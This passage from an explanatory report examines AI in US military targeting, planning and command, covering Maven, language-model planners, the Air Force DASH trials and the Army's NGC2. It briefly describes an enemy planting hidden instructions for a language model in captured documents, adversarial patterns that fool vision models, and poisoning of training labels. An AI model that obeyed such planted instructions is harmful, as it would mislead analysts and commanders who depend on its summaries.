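A large language model generates text from patterns learned from a huge body of writing. In Maven, it lets an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, such as which units have moved since yesterday. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. An anonymous NGA official told her that language models made targeting five times faster, on top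 of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Palantir's documents also list a tool that analyses files users upload and another that gives assistants access to an organisation's own data. A third helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, which is usually slow work. In 2023, Palantir demonstrated planned capabilities using an invented scenario, in which an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield and received several proposed courses of action.

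Officials have since confirmed that Maven uses language models, but have not confirmed that it works as the demonstration showed. Stanley said in a June 2026 court declaration that a government version of xAI's Grok supported targeting and intelligence work through Maven.

Language models introduce errors of their own. They can produce a plausible statement that no source contains, or drop a qualification, so that "possible launcher, poor visibility" becomes "launcher" in a summary. Double counting can return if a model summarises three versions of one sighting as "three reports" and leaves out where they came from. An enemy who expects staff to upload captured papers could also plant a document with hidden instructions for the model.

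An analyst can often see at a glance whether a yellow box surrounds a truck, but a sentence such as "activity at the base has increased this week" is harder to check, because it may rest on forty detections that somebody would have to open one by one. Links from each sentence to its sources help only if people have time to follow them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that failures in such systems can lead to misidentified targets even when a human remains formally in control.

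### Intelligence that no human has touched

In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA was already circulating intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that each product was labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label also showed whether a machine had analysed the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. In the same speech he said that a human might still need to double-check models used for targeting, warning or safe navigation.

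By September 2025 he was saying that Maven would begin sending wholly machine-generated intelligence to combatant commanders by June 2026, with the help of language models.

Public statements since then do not establish whether NGA met that date. In his account of 16 June 2026, Baker described an analyst still interpreting the images after the computer had sorted them, but this was one way of working and he may have left out others. In September 2026, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Stanley said that commanders now received satellite images with target detections in minutes, whereas they had once waited hours for new imagery. An image with targets marked on it is not a finished assessment, and it is unclear from Stanley's remark whether a person checks the image before it goes out.

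By Whitworth's account, fully automatic products existed a year before the deadline. It is still unclear whether language models now write finished assessments that reach commanders without human review. If they do, sending intelligence no longer needs human approval, even where a strike still does, and the officer who approves the strike might be the first person to look at the evidence.

### Deception, old data and misleading scores

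An enemy can exploit each step of fusion. In a 2020 exercise, Maven's software found a tank in satellite images, and a rocket launcher fired at it after a human approved the strike. Accounts differ on whether the target was an inflatable or a decommissioned tank. If an inflatable can stand in for a tank in an exercise, an enemy can also use one as a decoy.

Decoys undermine the Bayes calculation because the sensor's 5 per cent error rate covers only ordinary vehicles. If an enemy sets out four decoys for every launcher, and each decoy triggers the sensors as often as a real launcher, no number of alerts can raise the chance that a detected object is real above 20 per cent. A sensor that detects engine heat or radio traffic helps, because an inflatable decoy produces neither. The enemy can add heaters and transmitters, but that makes each decoy more expensive.

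Other tricks target the model directly. Researchers have designed patterns that barely affect what a person sees but make a computer-vision model misclassify an object. These patterns are harder to use outdoors, where the viewing angle and light keep changing. Someone with access to the training data could also mislabel images so that the model learns to ignore a particular vehicle.

Old data can mislead even when the enemy does nothing. Defense Daily's *NGA’s Latency For Imagery Improves But More Data Requires More Compute* reports that NGA at one point processed imagery 80 per cent faster than a year earlier, but Whitworth warned that growing data volumes could erode the gain. Faster processing also doesn't shorten the time since the satellite last passed overhead. Unless the map shows the age of each observation, a six-hour-old sighting looks the same as a fresh one.

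Records of buildings go out of date more slowly, and people may check them less often. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, the databases that planners used still listed the embassy at its former address.

Errors also pass from one step to the next. If each of the six fusion steps were right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all six would be right only about 53 per cent of the time. In practice, a later step may correct an earlier mistake or make it worse. CSIS gives no figure for how far errors spread through Maven.

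A model's confidence score can be wrong too. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance only if about nine in ten detections with that score prove correct. Testers can check this by collecting detections with similar scores and counting how many are right. Scores that were accurate in tests may become inaccurate when conditions change. Suppose the sensor in the launcher example wrongly flags 15 per cent of ordinary vehicles in a forest, instead of the 5 per cent it flagged in tests. After two independent alerts, the chance that the vehicle is a launcher is then about 27 per cent, but the software still shows 77 per cent.

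NGA accredits AI models using formal criteria and a standard "model card" for each. By late 2025 it had accredited two, one from its own Maven programme, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. In AFCEA's *Terabytes From Space*, Whitworth said he wanted to keep untested AI out of the combatant commands without creating a clearance process "where everyone sits and waits". Some waiting may be unavoidable, because a model that passed its tests on summer images has to be tested again for snow.

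## How does software generate and compare battle plans?

Once a staff has estimated where the enemy is, it works out what its own forces should do. It usually prepares several courses of action for the commander to choose from. This takes time the staff may not have, and developers of planning software hope to make it faster.

### What a planning staff does

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into analyzing the mission, developing courses of action, analyzing them and making the final decision. In the paper's example, a battalion has to secure a hill and a road. Two enemy companies and a platoon hold the ground in front, and most of another company waits behind them.

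In mission analysis, the staff read the higher headquarters' order and state the problem before anyone proposes a solution. They list the tasks the order names and those it only implies, such as clearing mines from a road that other units will need. They also list their constraints, the known facts, the assumptions they have to make and what the commander still needs to find out. Meanwhile, intelligence officers work out what the enemy could do and is most likely to do.

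The staff then develop several plans. The battalion might attack along the road, where it can move fast, or send a company over the ridges to take the hill from the side. Each plan must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in losses and risk, suitable for the mission, and clearly different from the others.

Officers test the plans in a war game, playing each one against the enemy's most likely response and noting where it fails. They compare the plans on criteria such as the chance of success and the expected losses. The commander then picks one, merges two, or tells the staff to keep working.

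Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) estimate in *MA-Bench* that a planning team takes a week or more to write a mission analysis. Any task the staff overlook at that stage will probably be missing from every plan they then develop.

### Optimisation over weapons and targets

Some planning problems can be solved with arithmetic. Suppose a staff have two missiles to fire at two targets: a launcher they value at 10 points and a radar they value at 6. The table gives the chance that each missile destroys each target.

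| | Launcher (10 points) | Radar (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Missile A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Missile B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Missile A has the better chance against the launcher, but using it there leaves the radar to missile B, for an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Swapping the missiles gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 11.2. Firing both at the launcher gives 9.4. Optimisation software looks for the assignment with the highest total, which in general means maximising

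Σⱼ vⱼ × [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)]

Here vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. Constraints limit each weapon to one target and rule out shots that are beyond range or cross closed airspace. Twenty weapons and ten targets allow 10²⁰ assignments, so the software uses mathematical shortcuts instead of trying them all.

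The method requires a value for each target, a probability for each weapon-target pairing and a rule for each constraint. Somebody has to turn the commander's priorities into those values, and anything left unquantified has no effect on the software's results.

### Search and learning in a simulator

A table of probabilities works less well when a plan has many moves and the enemy reacts to them. Software can instead play the plan out in a simulator. It can search ahead through moves and replies, as chess programs do. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which a program fights the same simulated battle many times and gradually favours the actions that earned the most reward. Both methods also need a list of possible actions, a scoring rule and an opponent.

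*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhengzhou University in China, points to weaknesses in this approach. A program trained on one set of units and weapons may do badly when someone adds a new missile. Many simulated opponents also follow a fixed script, so they don't test how a plan would work against an enemy that reacts to it.

In one system, language models draft a plan and a simulated opponent tries to defeat it. The opponent predicts where the attacker's most important units will go and shifts its defences accordingly. Compared with asking a language model for a plan in one step, the system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational cost by 41.7 per cent. These gains were measured in a single simulator. If the simulator has a radar's range wrong, a plan that exploits the error will still pass the test.

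### Language models that draft plans

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an early test of language models as planners, used a military version of the video game StarCraft II. The two US Army researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to move 16 friendly units across a river, destroy the defenders and seize an objective. The prompt described the terrain, included short extracts from military doctrine and gave the exact position of every unit on both sides. The model had to give each friendly unit one command and explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinct. A person could then ask for changes in plain English.

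COA-GPT produced plans in seconds and could adapt to a new map or a different enemy without retraining. The best reinforcement-learning program for the same scenario had first trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After human feedback, the best version of COA-GPT scored on average 3.4 per cent below a human expert.

The model also lost more friendly units than the expert did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because the model gave its commands once, at the start, while the expert steered the units throughout. That difference also means the trial did not compare them on the same task. The enemy mostly waited in fixed positions, and the model knew where every unit was, which no intelligence staff can guarantee.

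Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* that language models often confused directions and misread layouts when terrain was described in words. They therefore had a separate program draw a simplified map for each question and represent the terrain as a network of waypoints. They would let software write standard passages on its own, but want a person to check its predictions of where units will be.

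Park and colleagues propose a different technique for each planning step. A language model would read the order, simple rules would pick out the main features of the terrain, and a generative model would estimate where unseen enemy units are. An AI war game would then score the plans and show the commander the phases in which each one gains or loses an advantage. They have not yet tested this design.

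Some headquarters can't connect to a large commercial model, for security reasons or because the link is down. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant for the Brazilian Air Force that runs on a laptop graphics card. It answers questions using military manuals and cites the passages it used, but it does not generate plans. In a pilot, it got 8 of 10 multiple-choice questions right in 7.1 minutes. Four human analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. Three of them got all 10 right and the other got 8.

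The assistant was that fast only when it answered each question with just a letter. When it added short justifications, which an analyst would need to check the answers, the test took 20.3 minutes. Dantas and colleagues have not yet tested whether the assistant helps analysts do better work.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas that compared software with trained staff. The team responsible for the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System led the experiments, which were called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

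For DASH-1, in April, four companies and one Air Force team wrote tools for US and Canadian air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. Given something to attack, rescue or resupply, the tools had to suggest which actions were possible, permissible and desirable. Crews worked through one scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new software.

The official account *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to the humans'. But the crews did the unaided scenario first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

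In July, six companies and one Air Force team took part in DASH-2, an experiment in which crews with software competed against crews without it to choose the best available weapon for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the software was about as accurate as people.

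Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In an example he gave, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, one plan used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

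Such a mistake can lead software to recommend the worse plan. Suppose missile B in the earlier example has an infrared seeker, and cloud cuts its chance of success against either target to 0.1. Software without data on the cloud would still assign B to the launcher and A to the radar, with an expected score of 11.2 points. The plan's true expected score is 5.2, while swapping the two missiles would raise it to 8.6.

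Claude's remarks and the official claim of equal accuracy can both be true if the staff's plans also had faults. The official account does not give the staff's error rate. According to that account, one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that figure above 90 per cent.

Estimates of the speed advantage differ, presumably because they measure different things. Breaking Defense compared the time taken per plan and found a 400-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, described the machines' recommendations as 16 times faster (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*).

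In DASH-3, in September, seven teams again supplied software, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. The operators and the software had to produce courses of action for more varied problems than before, such as protecting a disabled navy ship or finding new bases for aircraft whose own base had been damaged. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

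The Air Force has since begun combining the tools. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment called MASH that brought together software from earlier rounds. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that decisions again came faster. In a later round, described in Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, a government-owned program ran competing companies' tools side by side.

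### Is 97 per cent against 48 a fair comparison?

The figures compare the best tool with the typical human result. If six tools each produced viable plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best of the six would score about 89 per cent on average through luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap, however, because if every tool were really at the human level of 48 per cent, the best would average only about 60 per cent. The official account doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans.

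Ohlund acknowledged several other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, put them under pressure and allowed them an hour. They also replaced the real performance data that staff knew with approximations, to keep the event unclassified. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

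These conditions favoured the software, but people in a war would also be tired and face unfamiliar problems. Both sides received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages in all, and Ohlund said the best software retained details that people forgot or misremembered, which is a real advantage.

Part of it came from human work, though, because the company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The figure of less than a minute covers only generating the plans, not this preparation. In a real headquarters, someone would have to repeat at least some of the preparation whenever the data or guidance changed.

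The result also depends on what counted as viable. Ohlund didn't define the term in either account, or explain whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force sponsored the tools, ran the trial and reported the score, so outsiders can't check how strict the standard was. The simulation didn't fully include weather, and organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97 per cent score therefore isn't proof that the software had stopped making mistakes like the one with the infrared weapon.

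Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for use by planning staffs. In the framework his team uses, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. DASH-3 is good evidence that software can draft short tactical plans much faster than people under pressure, and that at least one tool could do so with few errors once its developers had prepared the data. It is weaker evidence about how software compares with a trained staff working on a familiar problem, and it did not test planning for a campaign lasting weeks.

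### Checking takes longer than drafting

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the machine-generated plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. How much time such a draft saves depends on how long it takes someone to find and fix its faults.

In DASH-2, staff needed about 320 seconds per plan and the software 0.8. If every plan then takes c seconds to check, whoever wrote it, the software's advantage shrinks from 400-fold to

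(320 + c) ÷ (0.8 + c)

The software is still about 31 times faster with a ten-second check, but only 3.6 times faster with a two-minute check and 1.5 times faster with a ten-minute check. Beyond a certain point, faster drafting hardly helps, and a better way of checking would save more time.

Producing more plans can make errors harder to catch. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, which would take an officer ten hours to check at two minutes each. Claude described the errors as subtle, so the officer would also need to know the weapons well. Staff under pressure may accept the machine's choice without checking it, a tendency called automation bias.

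The DASH-2 tools ranked their recommendations, which could let staff check only the top few plans. But the software's scores are estimates, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high. Suppose each of 300 plans has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the simulator's estimates typically miss by 10 percentage points either way. The top-ranked plan will then appear to have a nearly 80 per cent chance, although it is no better than the others.

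A second program can do some of the checking. A computer can quickly test whether a plan exceeds the fuel supply or sends two aircraft through the same airspace. Huang and colleagues built a more demanding test, an adaptive opponent. Using it instead of a rule-based checker raised their measure of how far the defence suppressed an attack by 31.8 per cent. But if the planner and the checker rely on the same weapon data, any errors in that data will affect both.

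People can also check a plan more quickly when it includes the reasons behind it. An officer who sees that a plan depends on clear skies only needs to look at the forecast. This works for assumptions that the software lists, but not for factors that its developers overlooked and the software does not account for.

### Obeying every rule and missing the commander's intent

A plan can pass all these checks and still be the wrong one. Suppose the division wants to silence enemy howitzers so that a brigade can cross a river at dawn. Its planning software has data on the range and stock of every weapon and a list of protected sites, and it is set to silence the guns with the fewest resources. It proposes destroying a lightly defended bridge that carries the battery's ammunition, but the brigade needs that bridge to cross the river. The plan would defeat the purpose of the attack, even though it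 uses few resources, breaks no rule and would silence the guns.

Someone can add the bridge to the protected list and cloud to the weapon data, but commanders state their intent because they can't list every situation in advance. A scoring rule can't cover every situation either. COA-GPT's simulator gave ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy destroyed, and took away ten for each friendly unit lost. The published rules award nothing for seizing the objective, which was the point of the mission. Losing one unit to destroy one enemy nets zero points, even if the commander will need that unit tomorrow.

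Language models have an advantage here because they can read the intent in the commander's own words. To test how well they use this advantage, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 20 models the documents for ten invented crises and asked for a mission analysis of each. Another model then judged the analyses against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements.

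In the main comparison, the models' analyses met 58 per cent of the requirements when one document stated the answer outright, but only 33 per cent when the model had to infer it. The models repeated the higher headquarters' mission and intent well. They did worst at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding, meeting 31 per cent of those requirements.

In one scenario, US forces are protecting Cuban civilians, and the commander expects this to weaken the government in Havana. Claude Opus 5 listed the government's vulnerabilities in one section and called for the release of evidence of killings in another. But it left out the reasoning behind the whole operation, which was how protecting civilians would weaken the government.

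About 60 per cent of the failures were outright omissions like this, and fewer than 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements. An officer who checks a draft sentence by sentence may therefore find little wrong. To notice what is missing, he has to know what a good analysis would contain, which may mean doing much of it himself.

Three of the study's four authors work at Scale AI, the lead contractor for Thunderforge, the Pentagon's project to bring AI planning tools to its headquarters. The company therefore has an interest in the subject, though these scores don't make the technology it sells look good. The study has no human-written analyses for comparison, so the 62 per cent can't show whether the best model is worse than a trained staff. Four qualified planners graded a sample of the models' work and split evenly on 26 of 190 judgements.

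## How does a decision become an order that reaches the right unit?

Once a commander has chosen a plan, the staff turn it into orders that units can carry out. If a division's commander decides at 11 p.m. to silence the howitzers in the wood before a river crossing at dawn, an artillery battery must get the right coordinates, trust the message and have time to act on it.

### From headquarters to the gun crew

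A US Army operation order has five paragraphs, which cover the situation, the mission, its execution, supplies and medical care, and command and communications. The execution paragraph contains the commander's intent and a list of tasks for each unit. The last paragraph states who commands, from where and on which radio frequencies, and who takes over if the commander is killed.

All this takes time to write, so headquarters usually sends a short warning order first, which lets subordinates start moving fuel and ammunition before the plan is complete. If something changes later, a fragmentary order replaces only the affected parts. Moving the crossing from 5 a.m. to 3 a.m. takes one line, but the staff must also find every other line that depends on the time.

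Each level of command adapts the order for the one below. The division wants the enemy guns silent by 5 a.m. Its artillery headquarters gives the job to a battalion, which picks a battery and a number of shells. The battery then converts the coordinates into a direction and elevation for each gun. By a common rule of thumb, a headquarters spends at most a third of the available time on its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates. With six hours until the deadline, if three headquarters each use a full third of the time they have left, the battery gets about an hour and 47 minutes. An urgent fire mission skips most of this planning and goes out as a short message in a fixed format.

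The recipient has to know that the order is genuine. On a voice radio, he can challenge the sender with letters from a code table, and only someone with the same table can reply correctly. Data networks use cryptographic keys for the same purpose. The recipient then acknowledges the order. On the radio, "roger" means that the message arrived, and "wilco" means that the recipient will carry it out. He can say either without having understood the order, so subordinates repeat coordinates back or explain to the commander how they intend to do the task. An automatic receipt from a tablet shows only that the order reached the device, and the recipient may not have read it.

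After firing, the battery reports how many shells it used, the drone operator reports the damage, and the staff use both reports to decide whether to fire again.

### What software can write and send

Software is best at orders with a rigid layout. The air tasking order, which assigns all air missions for a 24-hour period, has an extremely rigid one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that its format suits machines better than human readers. It lists aircraft, call signs, targets, times, radio frequencies and how much fuel each aircraft will take from which tanker. Most of these details follow from the plan, but people make mistakes when they fill them in by hand. A program can fill them in quickly and check that the order doesn't commit any tanker to supply more fuel than it carries.

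The special instructions that go with the order are mostly prose for aircrews, and the two researchers see a limited role for language models in drafting them. They also suggest that software could apply the rules on sharing secrets and produce a version for each ally. An allied pilot needs to know that a corridor is closed, but not which sensor found the target beneath it. If the software removed the closure along with the reason for it, the pilot could fly through friendly artillery fire. Language is a smaller obstacle, and Military Times' *Commanders find new ways to leverage network in theater and training* (2024) reports that a US cavalry regiment built a tool that translates spoken English on the radio into text in an ally's language.

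Software can draft a fragmentary order in the same way, by comparing the changed plan with the order already in force. The draft will be wrong if the software has an old copy of that order.

Fire orders need the least writing. Maven already sends them to the artillery's system once a human approves. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that in the Army's Ivy Sting exercises, AI models nominated targets from sensor data and the commander decided whether to order a fire mission. Anduril, which supplied the software, wrote that soldiers at one exercise fired 26 live howitzer missions "digitally in seconds" while a team on the old system struggled with delays (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo*, 2025). The seconds presumably cover only transmitting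 the mission, because the crews still had to load and aim.

In all these uses, the software drafts orders for a person to approve. An officer who approves a target on a map may not check the fields the software filled in, such as the type of shell or the time of fire.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Under US doctrine, planning a day of air attacks takes three days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break down this timetable, which has been in use since the Vietnam War.

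| Stage | Hours before missions begin | Length | Mainly judgement | Mainly collecting, matching and copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | 12 hours | What the attacks should achieve | Little |
| Choosing targets | 60 to 36 | 24 hours | Which targets matter most | Keeping target lists and slides up to date across headquarters |
| Matching weapons and aircraft | 48 to 18 | 30 hours | Which weapon suits each target, and how to fly the mission | Finding out what each unit has available, then scheduling aircraft and tankers |
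| Writing and sending the order | 18 to 12 | 6 hours | A final review | Call signs, frequencies, refuelling times and formats |

The stages add up to 72 hours, but two of them overlap by 12. The order therefore goes out after 60 hours, and squadrons have the last 12 to prepare. Missions then run for a full day, so a target may not be struck until three or four days after the first guidance.

The timetable doesn't separate the hours within each stage spent thinking from those spent reconciling spreadsheets. Staffs have recently built the target list largely in Excel and PowerPoint, and different headquarters have worked from different copies because of secrecy rules and poor connections. If new intelligence moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it.

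Scheduling now takes about 12 to 18 hours. Nobody has yet built the system Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, but they expect its software to produce a schedule in minutes and people to review and revise it in a few hours. They expect writing the order to take only as long as checking it. If scheduling fell to four hours and writing to two, and nothing else changed, the cycle would shrink from 72 hours to between 54 and 60. A bigger cut would have to come from choosing targets and weapons, where more of the work is judgement.

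Flexibility may matter more than the total. The target list closes 36 hours before the missions start. Adding a target after that takes an aircraft from another mission, which frees one tanker, overloads a second and leaves an escort with no aircraft to protect. A few aircraft wait on call for urgent targets, but they can't handle dozens. One of the two researchers saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly frustrated because newly urgent targets had to wait for a later order. Software could recalculate the whole schedule and show how each change would disrupt other missions.

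Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders who see software work this quickly may underestimate how much time people need for the remaining judgements.

### Why data is a greater obstacle than software

In one example, a target needs four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. It can't determine whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile because that information is in the squadron's files, so somebody has to phone and ask.

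Similar gaps exist for weapon stocks, fuel, repairs and trucks. Units treat the information as their own paperwork and hesitate to share it, in case others misread it or find mistakes in it. The Pentagon promised to fix this in a major review twenty years ago. It has since made good progress on sharing the positions of friendly forces and intelligence about the enemy, but little on sharing data about stocks and qualifications. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to list their data and open it to AI systems.

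The software is less novel. FedEx, UPS and Amazon schedule deliveries on a huge scale every day, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that assigning weapons to targets is mathematically the same problem. The comparison supports their claim that the algorithms exist, but it is weaker evidence that they would work in war, where the enemy attacks vehicles and jams the reports that keep the data current. A complete, live record of which squadrons lack pilots or missiles would also be very useful to an enemy who gained access to it.

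### Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army's main attempt to share such data is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which will replace separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes NGC2 as having four layers.

| Layer | What it provides | Funding request for fiscal 2026 |
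|---|---|---|
| Application | The programs that soldiers and staffs use | $215 million |
| Data | One common source of information for all those programs | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Computers and storage, in the field and in the cloud | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Radios, satellite links and other connections | $1,742 million |

Computers and connections make up 89 per cent of the $3.3 billion. The data layer, which U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) calls the heart of NGC2, makes up 4 per cent. The Army has to buy radios for every unit but can copy software, so the split is weak evidence of which layer is hardest to build.

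The artillery and supply systems used to keep separate records on separate hardware. With a shared layer, a supply program can enter a convoy's position once, and an artillery program can read it before anyone fires across the convoy's route. Units can also add or drop programs without rebuilding the rest. "Down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story," an Army project manager told Heininger. Computing power and connections are scarce near the front, so access to the shared layer is harder there.

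Two divisions tested competing versions. In Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division used all four layers, with software from an Anduril-led team, in roughly monthly Ivy Sting exercises from August 2025 to March 2026. The 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii tried Lockheed Martin's version on older hardware in its Lightning Surge exercises. In May 2026 it ran one of these exercises from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines at once to link sensors, artillery and airspace control, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In June the Army chose one data layer for both divisions and put Anduril in charge, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, as partners.

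The exercises also grew. Army Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) reports that a May exercise in Colorado used more than 160 field computers and 2,500 devices under simulated cyber and electronic attack.

### "Ready to scale"

In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division took NGC2 to Fort Irwin, California, for a ten-day trial against an opposing force. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 10,000 people took part. On 29 July the Army announced that the system was "ready to scale". The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called it "functional but not optimized" and said his soldiers would spend the next year refining how they fight with it.

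Reporters at the trial saw some of the system's remaining problems. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system, and that others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish summary of American press reports, describes equipment that overheated at about 43°C and soldiers who laid wet T-shirts on satellite terminals to cool them. Hills also cut the links to drones. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) adds that some parts of NGC2 might not go forward.

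The Army says NGC2 let units attack more targets in less time, but its announcement gives no figures to compare with the old systems. The trial did show that a division could use the system in a large exercise, though it had faults that soldiers worked around.

In August, GAO reported on whether the Army could afford to extend NGC2 and do so on time. The Army wants to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found no schedule after fiscal 2027 showing which units get it in which year, and no estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs more than $1 billion, including hardware, software and licences. At that price, 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, before the corps and later upkeep, though armoured divisions will probably cost more than airborne ones. The Pentagon agreed to produce a schedule and a cost estimate.

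The Army has carried on in the meantime, giving Anduril a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion on 30 September. III Armored Corps in Texas is receiving only the computers and connections for now, while I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is to get all four layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander said in October that the pace depends on resources he doesn't control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Axios puts the Army's 2027 request for NGC2 at $4 billion, and Terrill gives $904 million for research and development. An Anduril executive said there was "not a locked plan" for later divisions (Defense Daily, *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps*).

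### When headquarters lose contact

Units can share a data layer only while the links between them work. An enemy can jam a radio link by drowning it in noise. Transmitting is also risky because the signal reveals the sender's location. Ellis said in 2024 that Russian forces struck almost instantly when anyone transmitted on a military network, Military Times reports. He wants commanders to choose which link to risk, for example satellites one day and 5G the next, according to *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026).

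Early trials avoided the problem. In spring 2024 the Army shared data between services and allies on a network that an official called "essentially pristine" in C4ISRNET's *How an experiment in New Jersey could shape the Army's future network* (2024). NGC2 has faced jamming at Fort Carson in Colorado, according to 陳's *美軍新指揮系統強到「干擾不了」 教官被迫手動關閉才能練斷訊*, which retells a Business Insider story. The network found new routes so quickly that trainers had to switch parts of it off by hand so that soldiers could practise losing the connection. Soldiers who then lost their satellite link switched to ordinary radio, located the jammer and destroyed it with mortars, after which the data connection returned.

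That is encouraging, but an Army test report cited by GAO found that the links were not "stressed to the fullest capacity" when they held up in an Ivy Sting exercise in early 2026. A capable enemy would also have more than one jammer.

When a network splits into parts that can't communicate, which engineers call a partition, a system can refuse to act until the parts agree, which may take hours. Or it can let each part act on what it knows, and the parts may contradict each other. Better software can't remove this choice. The CAP theorem, a result about distributed databases, shows that while messages between the parts are being lost, no system can both answer every request and guarantee that every answer reflects the latest data.

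Suppose a division has one headquarters north of a river and another south of it. Either can command the reserve, a battalion of four tank companies. At 2 a.m. jamming cuts the link between the headquarters, though each can still reach two of the companies. At 2.10 the northern headquarters sees ten enemy tanks near a bridge and orders the reserve north. At 2.15 the southern one sees thirty near a ford and orders it south. Both orders are genuine, and each makes sense given what its sender knows. Two companies drive north and two drive south, although a commander who could see both enemy columns would probably have sent most of the reserve to the ford. When the link returns at 3 a.m., the software can merge the two headquarters' maps in seconds, but the companies have been driving in opposite directions for about three quarters of an hour.

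The division could require both headquarters to agree before either moves the reserve. This would have kept the companies together, but they would not have moved while thirty tanks crossed the ford. With only two headquarters, neither can tell whether the other is cut off or destroyed. A third would allow a majority rule, under which any two that can still communicate may give orders but an isolated one may not.

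Time limits are another solution. The northern headquarters could lose its authority over the reserve after 30 minutes without contact, and the southern one could take over after 40. The two would then never command the reserve at the same time unless their clocks drifted ten minutes apart, but the reserve would have no commander for the ten minutes in between.

A clear statement of intent also helps. If the original order had said to keep the reserve for the ford, the northern headquarters would have had a reason to hold the bridge with something else.

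### Byzantine generals

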